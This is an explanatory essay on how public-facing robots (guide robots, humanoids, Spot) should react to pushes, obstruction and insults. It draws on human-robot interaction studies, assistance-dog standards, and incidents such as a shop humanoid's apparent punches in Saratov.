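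The robot's response also comes in stages. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, it moves aside or stands still when somebody is at a distance and may sit down if the person comes very close. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) adds that it gives visible and audible signals before it moves. These reports largely repeat the company's description of a new product and don't show how well it works. Shoppers would be less prepared than warehouse staff for a tall machine that suddenly kneels, and a shopper walking close behind it could trip.

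### Slow, unresponsive and switched-off robots

A robot's reactivity is different from its speed. A slow robot is highly reactive if it turns to follow everyone who waves, and a few children can lead it away from its user at half a metre per second. A delivery robot can travel fast and still have low reactivity if waves and shouts hardly alter its course. A robot's protective response must still be fast. At full speed, each extra tenth of a second before the guide robot brakes adds 10 centimetres to its stopping distance.

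An unresponsive robot reacts to neither provocation nor danger. The humanoid that kicked a boy in Urumqi may have been playing back a stored routine, though this has not been established. If it was, the boy's being within reach had no effect on its movements. Such a robot meets any limit on L, but it lacks low reactivity because it has no protective response to a person who is too close.

Switching off can be a very large response to a small stimulus. If a wave or a shout makes a guide robot shut down until somebody comes from the office to restart it, a passer-by can easily end its work and strand its user. A robot that pauses and then continues has reacted much less. TecnoAndroid reports that Agility wants to move away from robots that abruptly switch off near people and then need restarting. Switching off is also dangerous for robots that balance on two legs.

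### Why a two-legged robot has to react

A draft safety standard for industrial mobile robots from ISO defines a robot with "actively controlled stability" as one that needs active control to remain balanced and could become unstable without power. Such a robot can't ignore a push, and a simple model shows when it has to step. The model treats the robot as a weight on top of a light, stiff leg. If its centre of mass is at height h and a push sets it moving at speed v, then to come to rest it needs support at a distance

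x = v √(h / g)

in the direction of the push, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

A 60 kg humanoid might have its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, directly above its ankles, and feet that extend 12 centimetres in front of them. A 60-newton push from behind lasting a fifth of a second sets the robot moving at 0.2 metres per second, so x is about 6 centimetres, and the robot can keep its balance without stepping by pressing down with its toes. A push three times as hard makes x about 18 centimetres, which is beyond the toes, so the robot has to step forward. Swinging its arms or bending at the hips can help to a limited extent.

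A legged robot's effort to keep its balance grows with the force of a push, and it changes abruptly at a certain force. Just below that force the feet stay put, and just above it a leg swings forward, perhaps into somebody standing there. The robot can't wait for a clearer reading, as the guide robot does with separate stop and restart distances, because it would already be falling. Balance recovery is therefore an unavoidable exception to the rule that responses should be small, though designers can limit how fast the limbs move and operators can keep people out of their reach. The exception shouldn't extend to speech or to anything else the robot does after the push.

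Cutting the power would make matters worse. If this humanoid collapses and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases about 470 joules, more than 15 times the energy of the guide robot at full speed. A person underneath would absorb only part of that energy but could still be seriously injured. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the company added an external safety controller to an earlier Digit, but the robot fell when communication with it failed, which created new risks. Later versions have an onboard safety computer and come to a controlled stop before the power goes off, but Agility still kept them behind barriers.

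Falls are a normal part of using legged robots. Boston Dynamics wrote, when it had 1,100 Spot robots in use, that falls had become more frequent and more visible. A robot's behavior on the ground after a fall therefore matters too.

Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes a Unitree G1 that lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man who appeared to be its operator tried to catch it, but it thrashed its limbs as it hit the ground and struck him in the nose. The footage later shows him squatting with a nosebleed.

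The report rests on an online video, and the cause is uncertain. Eren Chen, who shared the footage on X in February 2026, blamed training that rewards the robot for doing whatever it takes to stand up again. Chen claims to work for Booster Robotics, another robot company, so he may not be impartial. Futurism found his explanation plausible because other videos show that G1s often, but not always, thrash when they fall. No investigation or log has confirmed his explanation.

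If Chen is right, the robot was trained to stand up as if this were urgent, when it was not. A falling robot has a fraction of a second to act, but one lying on the floor can usually wait. It could lie still until its sensors or a member of staff had confirmed that nobody was within reach, then get up slowly. Its limbs should be still during this time because people will naturally try to catch or lift a robot that falls.

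### The comparison with assistance dogs

Assistance dogs are a useful comparison because they too work among strangers in shops, stations and airports, and could hurt someone. Dog trainers also use "reactivity" in much the sense meant here. *Behavioral Criteria for Asking for Dog to Be Removed from an Airport*, from National Academies Press, requires a stable, even temperament "without anxiety, reactivity or aggression". *Public Access Standard Test Items*, from Psychiatric Service Dog Partners, an organisation for people with psychiatric service dogs, sets a more detailed standard. One milestone is that the dog can go through any situation with little or no change in its body language and level of excitement.

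PSDP allows a dog to startle but expects it to regain its composure quickly and turn its attention back to its handler with few or no reminders. The dog must also keep doing its job, so it fails if it hides from a crowd, just as it would if it lunged. When a friendly stranger approaches, the dog should greet them, ignore them or move out of the way, depending on its training and its handler's cue. The standard forbids growling, biting, baring teeth and lunging at people or other dogs.

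The airport criteria include the kind of exception that robots need. A dog should be quiet, but whining may be acceptable if it warns the handler of a panic attack or a drop in blood sugar. A dog that never made a sound would be calmer, but it would fail at a task that could protect its handler's health.

Several of these requirements could also apply to robots. Testers could measure how much a robot's behaviour changes after a sudden noise, how long it takes to return to its task, and whether it does its job throughout. The list of forbidden acts corresponds to a behaviour envelope. PSDP also recommends gradually exposing dogs to many environments, because a dog used to the sound of a power tool at home is less likely to fear a similar sound at the dentist's. Developers can likewise expose a robot to many kinds of noises and pushes before it meets the public.

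*Robots We Like to Live With* (Dautenhahn, 2004) describes the predatory sequence of dogs and their wild relatives, which runs from stalking and chasing to biting and killing. Breeders have altered this sequence for different jobs, and the best livestock-guarding dogs, when properly raised, show none of it. Similarly, a designer can leave kicks and punches out of a guide robot's repertoire, which is more dependable than teaching the robot when not to use them.

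Assistance dogs can also be a model for communication, though not always for calmness. Gácsi, Szakadát and Miklósi (2013), in *Assistance dogs provide a useful behavioral model to enrich communicative skills*, observed 32 trained dogs carrying a basket for their owners. Every dog and owner made eye contact at the start, usually without the owner calling the dog. The researchers suggest that robots of any shape could give similar signals through the way they face and move. But when given an impossible task, the dogs showed both a strong commitment to it and signs of confusion, which in dogs typically include yawning and pacing. A 60 kg robot that paced through a crowd would be a hazard.

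The comparison between assistance dogs and guide robots is weakest where it depends on the handler. An assistance dog works with somebody who knows it, notices signs of stress and can regain control within seconds, while the guide robot's nearest employee is two floors up. The dogs that Gácsi and colleagues studied had learned to be eager to please their owner and to work out even unclear instructions. A guide robot's user changes every few minutes, so a robot designed to comply as readily could obey whichever stranger spoke to it last.

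A dog may growl or raise its hackles before it bites, and PSDP advises handlers to watch for such signs. A robot's learned policy may give no warning before a dangerous movement, because it need not have any internal state that corresponds to rising stress. A humanoid with a calm temperament can also fall onto people.

Finally, a dog's temperament is fairly stable. Dautenhahn explains that the critical period for a puppy's social learning ends at about 16 weeks. Later training might modify the dog's personality, but its basic patterns of behaviour last for life, so it is reasonable to judge an adult dog by its past behaviour. However, an operator can replace the software on a whole fleet of robots overnight, and the results of earlier tests may then not apply to any of them.

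## The argument that predictable, restrained robots are safer

The argument for predictability and restraint is comparative, because people can foresee a robot's lunge and still get hurt. Of two robots with the same weight, speed and job, the one whose actions people can foresee, and which chooses the milder action when a situation is unclear, should injure fewer people. The argument has five premises:

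1. People and robots avoid collisions jointly, so people must be able to foresee what the robot will do.
2. Bystanders are untrained and usually meet a robot only briefly, so they cannot learn its habits.
3. Surprise itself injures people, because they flinch, dodge or fall.
4. Robots misread people, and a mistaken mild action is usually easier to undo than a mistaken forceful one.
5. Foreseeable behaviour lets operators supervise a robot and makes it clearer who is responsible for what it does.

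The most direct test would count injuries or collisions among people near two such robots. The experiments described below instead measured things such as how quickly people worked, how close they came to the robot and how safe they said they felt. Each result is evidence about injuries only if we make a further assumption, for example that people who coordinate quickly with a robot are less likely to collide with it.

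### Avoiding collisions together

When two people meet in a corridor, both usually adjust their paths. When a person meets a robot, the person may do most of the adjusting, so avoiding a collision depends on their being able to tell where the robot is going. In *Safe Spot*, Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) had 21 people walk past Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, 32 times each in a laboratory. In half the trials they met it head-on in a corridor 1.2 metres wide, and in the other half their paths crossed. In the corridor, people typically walked around the robot, which strayed less from a straight path than they did. When the paths crossed, the person reached the crossing point first in 81.5% of trials.

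*The role of predictability in cooperative and competitive joint action* (2017) found, in experiments on pairs of people, that being predictable helps a partner respond quickly in a cooperative task, while being unpredictable is useful in competition. The effect was similar when a schematic hand replaced one of the two people, so it did not depend on subtle body language. This suggests that predictability may also help people respond to robots, which mostly lack body language.

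Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested the idea with a real two-armed robot in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015). Eighteen people prepared tea orders with the robot, which reached for one of several coloured cups. The participant had to work out which cup it was reaching for and fetch the matching ingredients. Each participant did the task with three kinds of motion: predictable motion, legible motion, which swung away from the wrong cup, and what the researchers call functional motion, which came from a common type of planner that only has to reach the goal without hitting anything.

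When two possible cups stood close together, participants identified the right one fastest with legible motion and slowest with functional motion. Legible motion cut the time by 33% compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. The whole task also took significantly less time with predictable motion than with functional motion. Legible motion shortened the task further, but not by a statistically significant amount, partly because some participants looked back at the robot to check their guess.

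The functional planner produces a different path each time, and the researchers picked the least legible one from a small set. The experiment therefore shows how badly ordinary planning can perform, and it may usually perform better. When the cups were far apart, predictable motion worked as well as legible motion.

*Effects of movement speed and predictability in human–robot collaboration* (2017) reports a virtual-reality experiment that tested predictability and speed separately. People working alongside a robot in a simulated factory performed worse when its path was less predictable, and they reported a higher task load and more anxiety when it moved faster. Slowing a robot down may therefore calm people without helping them to coordinate with it. However, people in virtual reality know that the robot can't hurt them, and these participants, unlike bystanders, shared a task with it.

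Together, these experiments support the claim that people coordinate better with a robot whose actions they can predict. It is reasonable to infer that people also collide with such a robot less, but none of the experiments tested this.

Predictability could also backfire by making people careless. Suppose passers-by look at an erratic robot in 90% of encounters and at a predictable one in only 50%. If the erratic robot makes a dangerous move once in 100 encounters, it does so while the passer-by isn't looking once in 1,000 encounters. If the predictable robot makes a dangerous move once in 10,000 encounters, that rate is once in 20,000. But if it is predictable only in ordinary conditions and makes a dangerous move once in 500 encounters, the rate is once in 1,000, the same as for the erratic robot.

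People become calmer around a robot that behaves simply. Rocking Robots' *unpredictable robot movements lead to human discomfort* describes an experiment in which people walked along a virtual corridor towards a robot that kept to a straight path. Over repeated encounters, they reported less arousal and showed smaller skin conductance responses, another sign of arousal. The researchers credited the robot's simple, predictable movement. However, the experiment had no erratic robot for comparison, and people who are calm around a robot may still look at it.

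Making a robot erratic is an unreliable way to keep people alert. Some of the tea-makers leaned away from the functional motion, but most were comfortable working while the robot was still moving. Their main complaint was that the robot was hard to coordinate with. Dragan and colleagues suspect that the laboratory setting made people trust the robot too much. An operator would do better to assume that some passers-by will not be looking, however the robot moves, and to provide a safety function that works without their attention.

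People may also exploit a predictable robot. A shopper who knows that the guide robot always brakes can step in front of it to save two seconds. A robot that sometimes failed to brake would discourage this, but it would sometimes hit someone. Stepping in front of the robot mainly delays its user, although each stop can also endanger anyone walking behind.

### Brief encounters with strangers

*A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) draws on 42 years of combined experience of putting robots in public places. It describes very brief, one-off encounters with people who did not intend to interact with the robot. These people may find a service robot unpredictable because it is new to them or because it communicates little.

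The most detailed observations come from a New York plaza, where two rubbish bins on wheels moved among the café tables for 10 hours in total in 2022. Hidden researchers steered the bins with joysticks, and no signs explained their purpose. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) reports 274 interactions identified on video and interviews with 65 people or groups.

New users were hesitant and tested the robots by waving, whistling, holding up rubbish and, in some cases, covering the camera. They also read meaning into movements that had none. When a robot wobbled on bumpy ground after a question, people took it as a "yes". One girl dropped her rubbish into the bin and took a technical delay as a refusal. When one robot bumped the other to free it, another girl asked whether they were fighting.

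These people formed expectations within seconds, but they were often wrong. A passer-by who thinks a wobble means "go ahead" may step in front of a robot that has not detected them. The study is limited evidence about autonomous robots, because the operators often had to improvise, and people who stop to play with a moving bin may differ from those who hurry past. But it strongly supports the claim that strangers have to guess what a robot will do.

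However, people in a town can get used to a type of robot. In the same plaza, a woman who had already used the robots showed a newcomer how they worked by asking a bin whether it wanted her rubbish and announcing its "yes" aloud. Starship's delivery robots have been on the streets of Tallinn since 2015. Maasikamäe (2024) tested lights, sounds and movements for them there in *How to Share Sidewalks With Autonomous Robots?*, and notes that the pedestrians were already used to the robots. Tourists and small children, though, will still be meeting such robots for the first time.

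Familiarity with a robot doesn't always make people feel safer. In the Spot study, the 11 people who had already encountered the robot in person rated its safety at 3.3 out of 5 on average, against 3.5 for the 10 who knew it only from photos and videos. Some participants said their confidence grew over the trials, but others lost confidence when the robot seemed to stumble or when it sometimes stopped and sometimes kept walking. The gap is small, and the two groups may differ in other ways, but people who encounter a robot repeatedly can notice that it is inconsistent as well as learn its habits.

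This premise also poses a problem for the predictability argument, because if strangers have no time to learn a robot's habits, consistency alone won't help them. The robot has to match expectations they already have. Maasikamäe observes that a pedestrian about to turn left starts drifting left well before the turn, and that others adjust their paths. A robot could drift before its turns too. Relying on familiar movements can fail when a movement has more than one meaning. Most people who commented on Spot's low, crouching walk found it less threatening than its upright one, but one was reminded of an animal stalking prey and felt that the robot might pounce.

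### Startle, falls and crowds

A robot can injure people without touching them. Someone who jumps out of its way may fall off a kerb, knock over a child or walk into the path of a trolley. Maasikamäe, who had tested Starship robots for almost seven years, has often seen them turn abruptly through 90 degrees and cut off a passer-by. She also describes them stopping and starting without warning. Liang and colleagues, citing earlier fieldwork, report that sudden stops startled passers-by, who took evasive action.

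These accounts are good evidence that robots startle people in ordinary use, and Maasikamäe's is notable because she worked for the company whose robots she criticises. Neither source gives figures for falls or injuries, so it remains unknown how often startled people fall or get hurt.

Gentler movement seems to help. In *Collaborative Meat Processing in Virtual Reality* (2018), people preferred a large industrial robot that slowed gradually as it approached them to one that came faster and slowed abruptly. We can't tell whether the speed or the abruptness mattered more.

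Injury research has concentrated on direct impact. *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas* (Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021) reviews crash tests with dummies representing children aged six and ten. Robots weighing 80 to 200 kg, moving at 0.55 or 1.66 metres per second, were unlikely to cause even minor or moderate injury. Research on industrial robot arms, however, suggests that machines above 16 kg should almost stop when people are near. Salvini and colleagues conclude that mobile robots need their own injury criteria. If the dummy tests are representative, falls and secondary collisions could account for a large share of the harm, but this is speculation without counts of those incidents.

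Crowds add other hazards. A person who is hit in a crowd may have no room to step back and may be crushed against a wall or other people. A wheel can roll over a foot, and a protruding part can catch a coat or bag strap and drag the wearer along. At a station, streams of people move in opposite directions and surge when a train arrives. The robot may also have large blind areas. Salvini and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair with a laser scanner on top and proximity sensors near the floor, which leaves much of the space between them uncovered.

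A cautious robot can itself surprise people in a crowd. Salvini and colleagues give the example of a robot that stops suddenly to avoid one pedestrian, causing harm to the people behind it. They suggest that in some crowds, gently pushing one person ahead would be less dangerous than stopping and risking a pile-up. They propose this for further work and don't report a test of it.

Whether a stop is dangerous depends on how hard the robot brakes. If somebody is following a guide robot at 1 metre per second, 0.4 metres behind it, they may need a second to notice that it is slowing. If the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the follower walks into it after 0.9 seconds. If it brakes at 0.25 metres per second squared, the gap is still about 0.28 metres when the follower starts to react.

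But gentle braking is too slow for an emergency. If a child were running towards the robot, and the robot still took 0.2 seconds to register an obstacle, braking at this lower rate would require it to detect the child from almost 15 metres away to stop before they met, instead of 4.3 metres with hard braking. The robot therefore needs hard stops too, but should make one only when the danger in front is greater than the risk of hurting the person behind.

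### Mistakes that people can undo

The case for restraint starts from the fact that robots often misinterpret what people do. For example, a robot may need to tell a deliberate tap on its arm from an accidental collision. Salvini and colleagues call this one of the hardest technical problems in physical contact, because the robot has to decide very quickly and avoid false alarms. Human judgement does not remove the problem, since the hidden operators in the New York plaza sometimes failed to notice people's requests.

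A short calculation shows why a robot that is often wrong should be restrained. Imagine that a woman with her back to the guide robot is blocking its way. The robot can wait, or it can touch her shoulder to get her to move. Let p be the probability that touching her is harmless, D the cost of waiting when a touch would have been fine, and H the cost of touching her when it does harm. Touching her has the lower expected cost only if

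(1 − p) × H < p × D, which means p > H / (H + D)

If the harm from a mistaken touch is 100 times as bad as a delay, the robot should be more than 99% confident before it touches someone. That confidence also has to be accurate. If its confidence is 99.5% but it is right only 90% of the time, touching people is on average 10 times as bad as one delay, while waiting is 0.9 times as bad. Learned systems can be overconfident in situations unlike their training, which is another reason for restraint around strangers.

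Salvini and colleagues describe an imaginary airport scene in which a humanoid robot carrying luggage gently touches the shoulder of a person in its way. The person spins round and knocks the robot off balance, and it throws its arms forward to steady itself. An arm strikes a passer-by and bounces off, which sends the robot toppling towards a robotic wheelchair. The wheelchair jerks clear and rolls over an elderly person's foot. Each machine responds sensibly, but together the responses injure somebody who had nothing to do with the original touch. The example shows how strong reactions can combine in a crowd, though it provides no evidence of how often this happens.

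Doing nothing can also have irreversible consequences. A robot that stops in an emergency exit blocks people who have only seconds to get out, and one that freezes in a busy corridor can become an obstacle. Stillness also doesn't reassure everyone. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred to stay further from a four-legged robot when it stood still, because they found its intentions harder to understand and worried that it would move suddenly.

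The premise still holds despite this objection if restraint means choosing the action whose failure does the least lasting harm. In a corridor, that may mean pulling over to the wall at low speed instead of stopping in the middle. But the robot then has to recognise what kind of place it is in, and it can get that wrong too. The reasoning is sound where a forceful mistake is much worse than a cautious one, as in most of a guide robot's encounters with strangers. It remains an argument from the likelihood and severity of mistakes, because none of these studies compared the injuries caused by restrained and forceful robots.

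### Supervision and responsibility

An operator who knows what a robot should do can notice when it does something else. If a guide robot may never leave the ground floor or exceed 1 metre per second, an employee with no training in robotics can recognise a breach and press the stop button. If the robot's policy allowed almost any movement, the same employee would have to judge each movement as it happened.

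People also want to know who is in charge. In the New York plaza, some people first reacted to a moving bin by looking around for its owner, and interviewees asked who was behind the project and who would see the camera footage. One man followed a robot, demanding to know who was responsible, and eventually pulled it over. The incident is consistent with the idea that not knowing who operates a robot can provoke hostility, but one case can't establish it.

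People can know what a robot will do and still supervise it badly. The manager at the controls in Urumqi may have known that the kick was coming. Watching a robot that almost never goes wrong is also dull, so an employee may miss the one dangerous movement in a month. An automatic limit on speed or distance does not depend on anyone's attention, and engineers can write one only if they have decided in advance what the robot may do.

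Foreseeable behaviour can also shift blame without preventing harm. Salvini and colleagues imagine a running-companion robot that catches a passer-by's handbag and breaks its strap. The passer-by asks the runner to pay. The runner turns to the manufacturer, which refuses because its manual told users to slow down near pedestrians. The robot behaved as documented, but the passer-by never saw the manual. An operator might similarly argue that a bystander should have expected a collision and moved.

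A written description of normal behaviour still makes such disputes easier to investigate, because an investigator can compare it with the robot's log and see whether the machine, the operator or the instructions were at fault. There is much less evidence that such a description reduces injuries, which would require operators to watch more closely or correct faults sooner. None of the studies described here measured either.

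### Felt safety and actual safety

Many studies of robots near people measure how safe participants felt, but people can feel safer around a robot without being at lower risk of injury. Feeling safe still matters, because fear can keep people away from a station or a shop, and Salvini and colleagues treat stress and anxiety as hazards alongside physical injury.

*Look to my Lead*, by Chonkar, Hemkumar and colleagues, demonstrates this with an experiment in which 26 people each passed a Spot robot in a hallway five times. The robot walked alone, beside a researcher, on a leash, in a service dog's harness, or in front of a researcher who pretended to steer it with a game controller. It always steered itself and ran the same software, moving to the far side of the hallway when it came within 8.5 metres of the participant.

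When participants ranked the five arrangements at the end, they placed the leash, the harness and the game controller highest for safety. They also ranked the robot with the game controller as the most under control. The controller was a sham that gave the researcher no control, whereas a real handler might be able to intervene in an emergency. Participants' ratings directly after each walk showed few significant differences, so the effect appeared mainly when they compared the arrangements.

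Hashimoto and colleagues found a similar gap in the Spot study, which compared two ways of walking. The "dominant" version trotted on extended legs with its arm raised, while the "submissive" version crawled on bent legs with its arm pulled in. Both had a top speed of 0.5 metres per second. Participants rated the submissive robot safer, at 3.5 out of 5 against 3.2, and 11 of the 21 described the dominant one more negatively in their comments. Several called it scary or intimidating.

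Yet the researchers found no significant difference in how close people came to the robot in the corridor, how long the two took to pass each other, or who reached the crossing first. The experiment was small, its participants were mostly young and well educated, and all of them already knew of the robot, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also varied the robot's posture and gait but not its predictability. It supports the view that a meek appearance makes people feel better, but offers no evidence that it makes them safer.

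Similarly, in the tea experiment, legible motion let people identify the robot's goal a third faster than predictable motion did, but they felt equally safe with both. People also tended to say the legible motion was what they would have expected, apparently because it was easier to work with. But when 16 people in an online follow-up pictured the motion they expected before watching videos of both kinds, they chose the predictable one about 70% of the time. Asking people afterwards whether a robot was predictable may therefore measure how well the task went.

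Questionnaires could seriously mislead an operator who relied on them to judge a guide robot's safety. Giving an employee a dummy controller might raise people's ratings of the robot's safety without changing its braking distance, its blind spots or its chance of hitting a running child.

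## How a robot should respond to pushing, insults and obstruction

In early September 2026, a video from an electronics shop in the Russian city of Saratov spread across social media. A customer holds out his hand to a humanoid robot called Syoma. The robot does not take his hand, and he pushes the robot on the shoulder. Seconds later it moves towards him with what look like punches and kicks, until staff take hold of it and switch it off.

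Pushing a robot is a **provocation**, which here means any act by a person that tests, obstructs, insults or physically disturbs a robot. A robot that works among the public will face many provocations, and its designers have to decide in advance how it should respond.

### What is known about Saratov

The shop, Volga Store, wrote on Instagram that Syoma had got out of control and tried to attack a customer, and joked that the robot was having its emotions restarted, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem*. Reports based on the shop's post say that nobody was hurt.

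Nobody has publicly established why the robot moved as it did. Aktuálně.cz lists a technical fault, a badly programmed reaction, remote control and a prepared sketch as possibilities. ENTER.CO adds that the robot may have been trying to recover its balance. That fits the timing poorly, because a falling robot has to step within a fraction of a second. Monitor's *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026) describes a light push and a gap of a few seconds before the blows.

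A delay of a few seconds would be consistent with either a person choosing a stored routine on a controller or software detecting a push and then playing a response. According to some reports, Syoma may have been a Unitree G1, for which Unitree offers both remote control and fighting routines. But as ENTER.CO stresses, nobody has confirmed the model or shown that the movements came from such a routine.

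The evidence that the incident was staged is circumstantial. The shop often uses Syoma in its advertising, including a series of videos called "Syoma goes on a date", and it reportedly promised the customer a new smartphone. iXBT.com's *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине* (2026) points out that the young woman behind the counter showed almost no alarm. All this is also consistent with a real accident that the shop decided to treat as a joke.

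The Saratov footage is reasonable evidence that a robot in a shop could make fighting movements within reach of customers. It is not evidence that the robot was angry, or even that it made a decision, though many viewers thought it had lost its temper. *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* (Ameesha S, 2026) quotes one who thought it had been pushed too far and had "its pride too". A robot doesn't need to punch to sell phones, so a business using one could have such routines removed. This would guard against both a bad rule and a careless person controlling the robot remotely, without anyone having to find out which was to blame in Saratov.

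### How often people mistreat robots

Field observations show that mistreatment is a normal part of working in public, though they give few usable figures for how often it happens. For *How safe are service robots in urban environments?*, Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues (2010) watched people around robots at a public demonstration in South Korea. Young people were extremely curious and "quite often" aggressive. The researchers called the aggression bullying, meaning improper and violent behaviour intended to damage a robot or impede its work. They described their results as preliminary.

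*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes a Japanese research programme that put a robot in a shopping centre. Many children persistently blocked its way, some insulted it, and a few of the encounters ended in kicks or punches.

In *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018) collect estimates of robot abuse from earlier work. These range from 8% for explicit physical abuse, a figure from the shopping-centre research, to just under 50% for verbal aggression. The two figures come from different settings and cover different acts, so an operator cannot use them to forecast how many shoppers will push a guide robot. They do suggest that insults are much more common than blows, and that most people do neither.

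People often disturb a robot without hostile intent. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes a Furhat, a tabletop head with a projected face, that spent three days in a large church in the United Kingdom asking visitors about their visit and answering questions on the building's history. Many children and adults touched its face, although a plinth stood in the way. This could have damaged its motors, which push back to hold the head in position. Other visitors mistook the separate microphone for a button, leaned on its plinth to photograph the church, or stepped into the cordoned area among the power cables. The researcher on duty stepped in to stop someone touching the robot only once, when a person tried to roll its head.

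The observations come from one researcher's field notes, without video or counts, but they show how hard it would be for a robot to judge people's motives. A tourist leaning on the equipment and a teenager leaning on it for a dare produce much the same sensor readings. The robot's response should therefore be safe whether or not the person means harm.

### Ignoring, stopping and withdrawing

The mildest response is to carry on with the task. This suits insults best, because words do not damage a robot and a person looking for a reaction gets none. It works less well for physical provocation, because a robot that ignores a hard shove risks falling, and one that ignores a person blocking its way will run into them.

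A robot should stop immediately when someone blocks its way, because stopping protects that person. But stopping also gives the person blocking it what they wanted. A child who finds that stepping in front of a robot halts it can make a game of it for as long as they like. This may partly explain why obstruction in the shopping centre was so persistent, although the researchers' summary of the study includes no test of that explanation.

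Withdrawal is the response with the best evidence. Brščić and colleagues combined a statistical model of when children abuse robots with a simulator of how pedestrians move. This let the robot estimate whether abuse was likely and leave before it happened. In trials in a shopping centre, the robot suffered less abuse when it used this system.

Suppose such a planner must choose between a direct route with a 10% chance of an episode that would delay the robot by five minutes, and a detour that takes 20 seconds longer but has only a 2% chance of one. The expected delay is 30 seconds on the direct route and 26 seconds on the detour, so the detour is slightly better. If episodes last only three minutes, the expected delays are 18 and 23.6 seconds, and the robot should take the direct route.

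Predicting abuse has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. A robot that steers away from groups of children also avoids children who wanted to ask it something. Its route becomes harder to foresee, because passers-by cannot see the forecast that made it turn. Strait and colleagues go further and suggest modelling individuals, so that a robot could avoid those who tend to be aggressive. In a shopping centre, that would mean identifying strangers and keeping records of their behaviour, which is a serious intrusion on privacy for the sake of fewer kicks. A forecast based on place, time and group size does not require such records.

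A robot can also withdraw from a conversation. The church robot ended the exchange if visitors repeatedly refused to talk about the church. When it did this to one group, a member called it "a whore". The robot spoke with a feminine voice, and sexist abuse of talking machines is common. This is a single case, and the group had already been testing the robot, but it shows that even a mild refusal can draw an insult. The insult did no damage, and the robot had no need to answer it because the conversation was over.

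### Asking people to stop and calling for help

A spoken request can work on someone who has not realised that they are in the way, but appeals seem to do little against deliberate abuse. In their review of earlier experiments, Strait and colleagues conclude that people are generally unmoved by robots' pleas for sympathy. They also describe a 2007 video in which staff of a technology site hit Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot, smashed it against a table and strangled it. Pleo's makers had given it several reactions meant to arouse empathy, but the testers laughed throughout. Because they had set out to test the robot, their behaviour is weak evidence of how shoppers would act, but a whimper evidently does not always stop people and may entertain them.

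Bystanders might be easier to move emotionally. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 201 people one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long, of someone mistreating a robot. Viewers reported more anger on average when the robot was two-legged (4.19) or humanoid (4.12) than when it was a six-legged "spider" (3.04). Some who saw the spider reasoned that the abuse was no big deal because the robot could feel no pain. The robot's shape may not account for the whole difference, because the abuse also differed between the videos. One person broke the spider's legs, while others kicked or shoved the two upright robots.

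The study measured feelings, and a viewer's anger at home doesn't show that a shopper would confront a group of teenagers. A wheeled guide robot, which looks little like a person, might also arouse less sympathy than the humanoid did. Sympathy can also come too late. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* reports an outpouring of support for hitchBOT, a robot that hitchhiked thousands of miles with the help of strangers, but only after vandals in Philadelphia tore off its head and arms. There is a moral objection to asking bystanders for help as well, because it moves the risk from a machine to a member of the public, who may get hit.

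Staff are better placed to step in, because they know the robot, have authority over the premises and can tell a prank from an emergency. In Saratov, employees ended the incident by holding the robot and switching it off. But staff can help only if they are nearby and the robot does not call them too often. If a robot in the church had raised an alarm at every touch, it would have kept its attendants busy all day, and they would soon have stopped coming.

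### Answering in kind

*The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues, 2024) tested how people nearby see a robot that answers rudeness with rudeness. Each of 24 students at a Swedish university sat beside a researcher playing another customer, while Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator, served them both. In one of the four scripts, the customer said he did not expect decent coffee and told the robot to be fast, and the robot replied that he had to wait and asked if he was blind.

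After each script the students rated the robot's behaviour and their own feelings from 1 to 5. The averages were:

| Robot and customer | Robot's behaviour justifiable | Robot's behaviour fair | Robot's behaviour socially acceptable | Observer felt safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite robot, polite customer | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.58 | 4.67 |
| Polite robot, rude customer | 4.12 | 3.83 | 4.50 | 3.79 |
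| Rude robot, polite customer | 1.87 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 3.58 |
| Rude robot, rude customer | 3.21 | 3.12 | 2.50 | 2.88 |

The students judged a robot's rudeness much less harshly if the customer had been rude first, but they still thought a polite answer was fairer and far more acceptable. The last column, which matters most for safety, shows that when the customer was rude, observers felt safer if the robot stayed polite. They felt least safe when both were rude. Answering rudeness with rudeness may satisfy a sense of fairness towards the offender, but it makes other people in the room feel less safe.

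Faced with a rude customer, the polite robot did score lower than the rude one for responsiveness (2.95 against 3.57) and for being humanlike (2.82 against 3.18). A perfectly courteous robot can seem not to have noticed the rudeness, and a brief neutral acknowledgement might fix that without an insult. The experiment was small, and its participants were students who had programmed Pepper. It also tested only words, so it doesn't show that people find a kick more justifiable after a push.

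### The dispute over retaliation

Those who reject all retaliation argue that an operator can repair or replace a robot, while a person may suffer a lasting injury. The robot may also have mistaken an accident for an attack, and it may hit somebody else. The reasoning about a touch on the shoulder applies even more strongly to a blow.

Opponents of complete passivity argue that it also harms people. In a 2010 study, Salvini and colleagues warned that unchecked abuse could seriously hinder the use of robots and threaten safety, and they asked designers to deal with it from the start. The safety concern is fair, because a shove can topple a robot onto a child, and a blow can knock a scanner out of alignment so that the robot later fails to detect someone who never touched it. Abuse can also upset the people who witness it.

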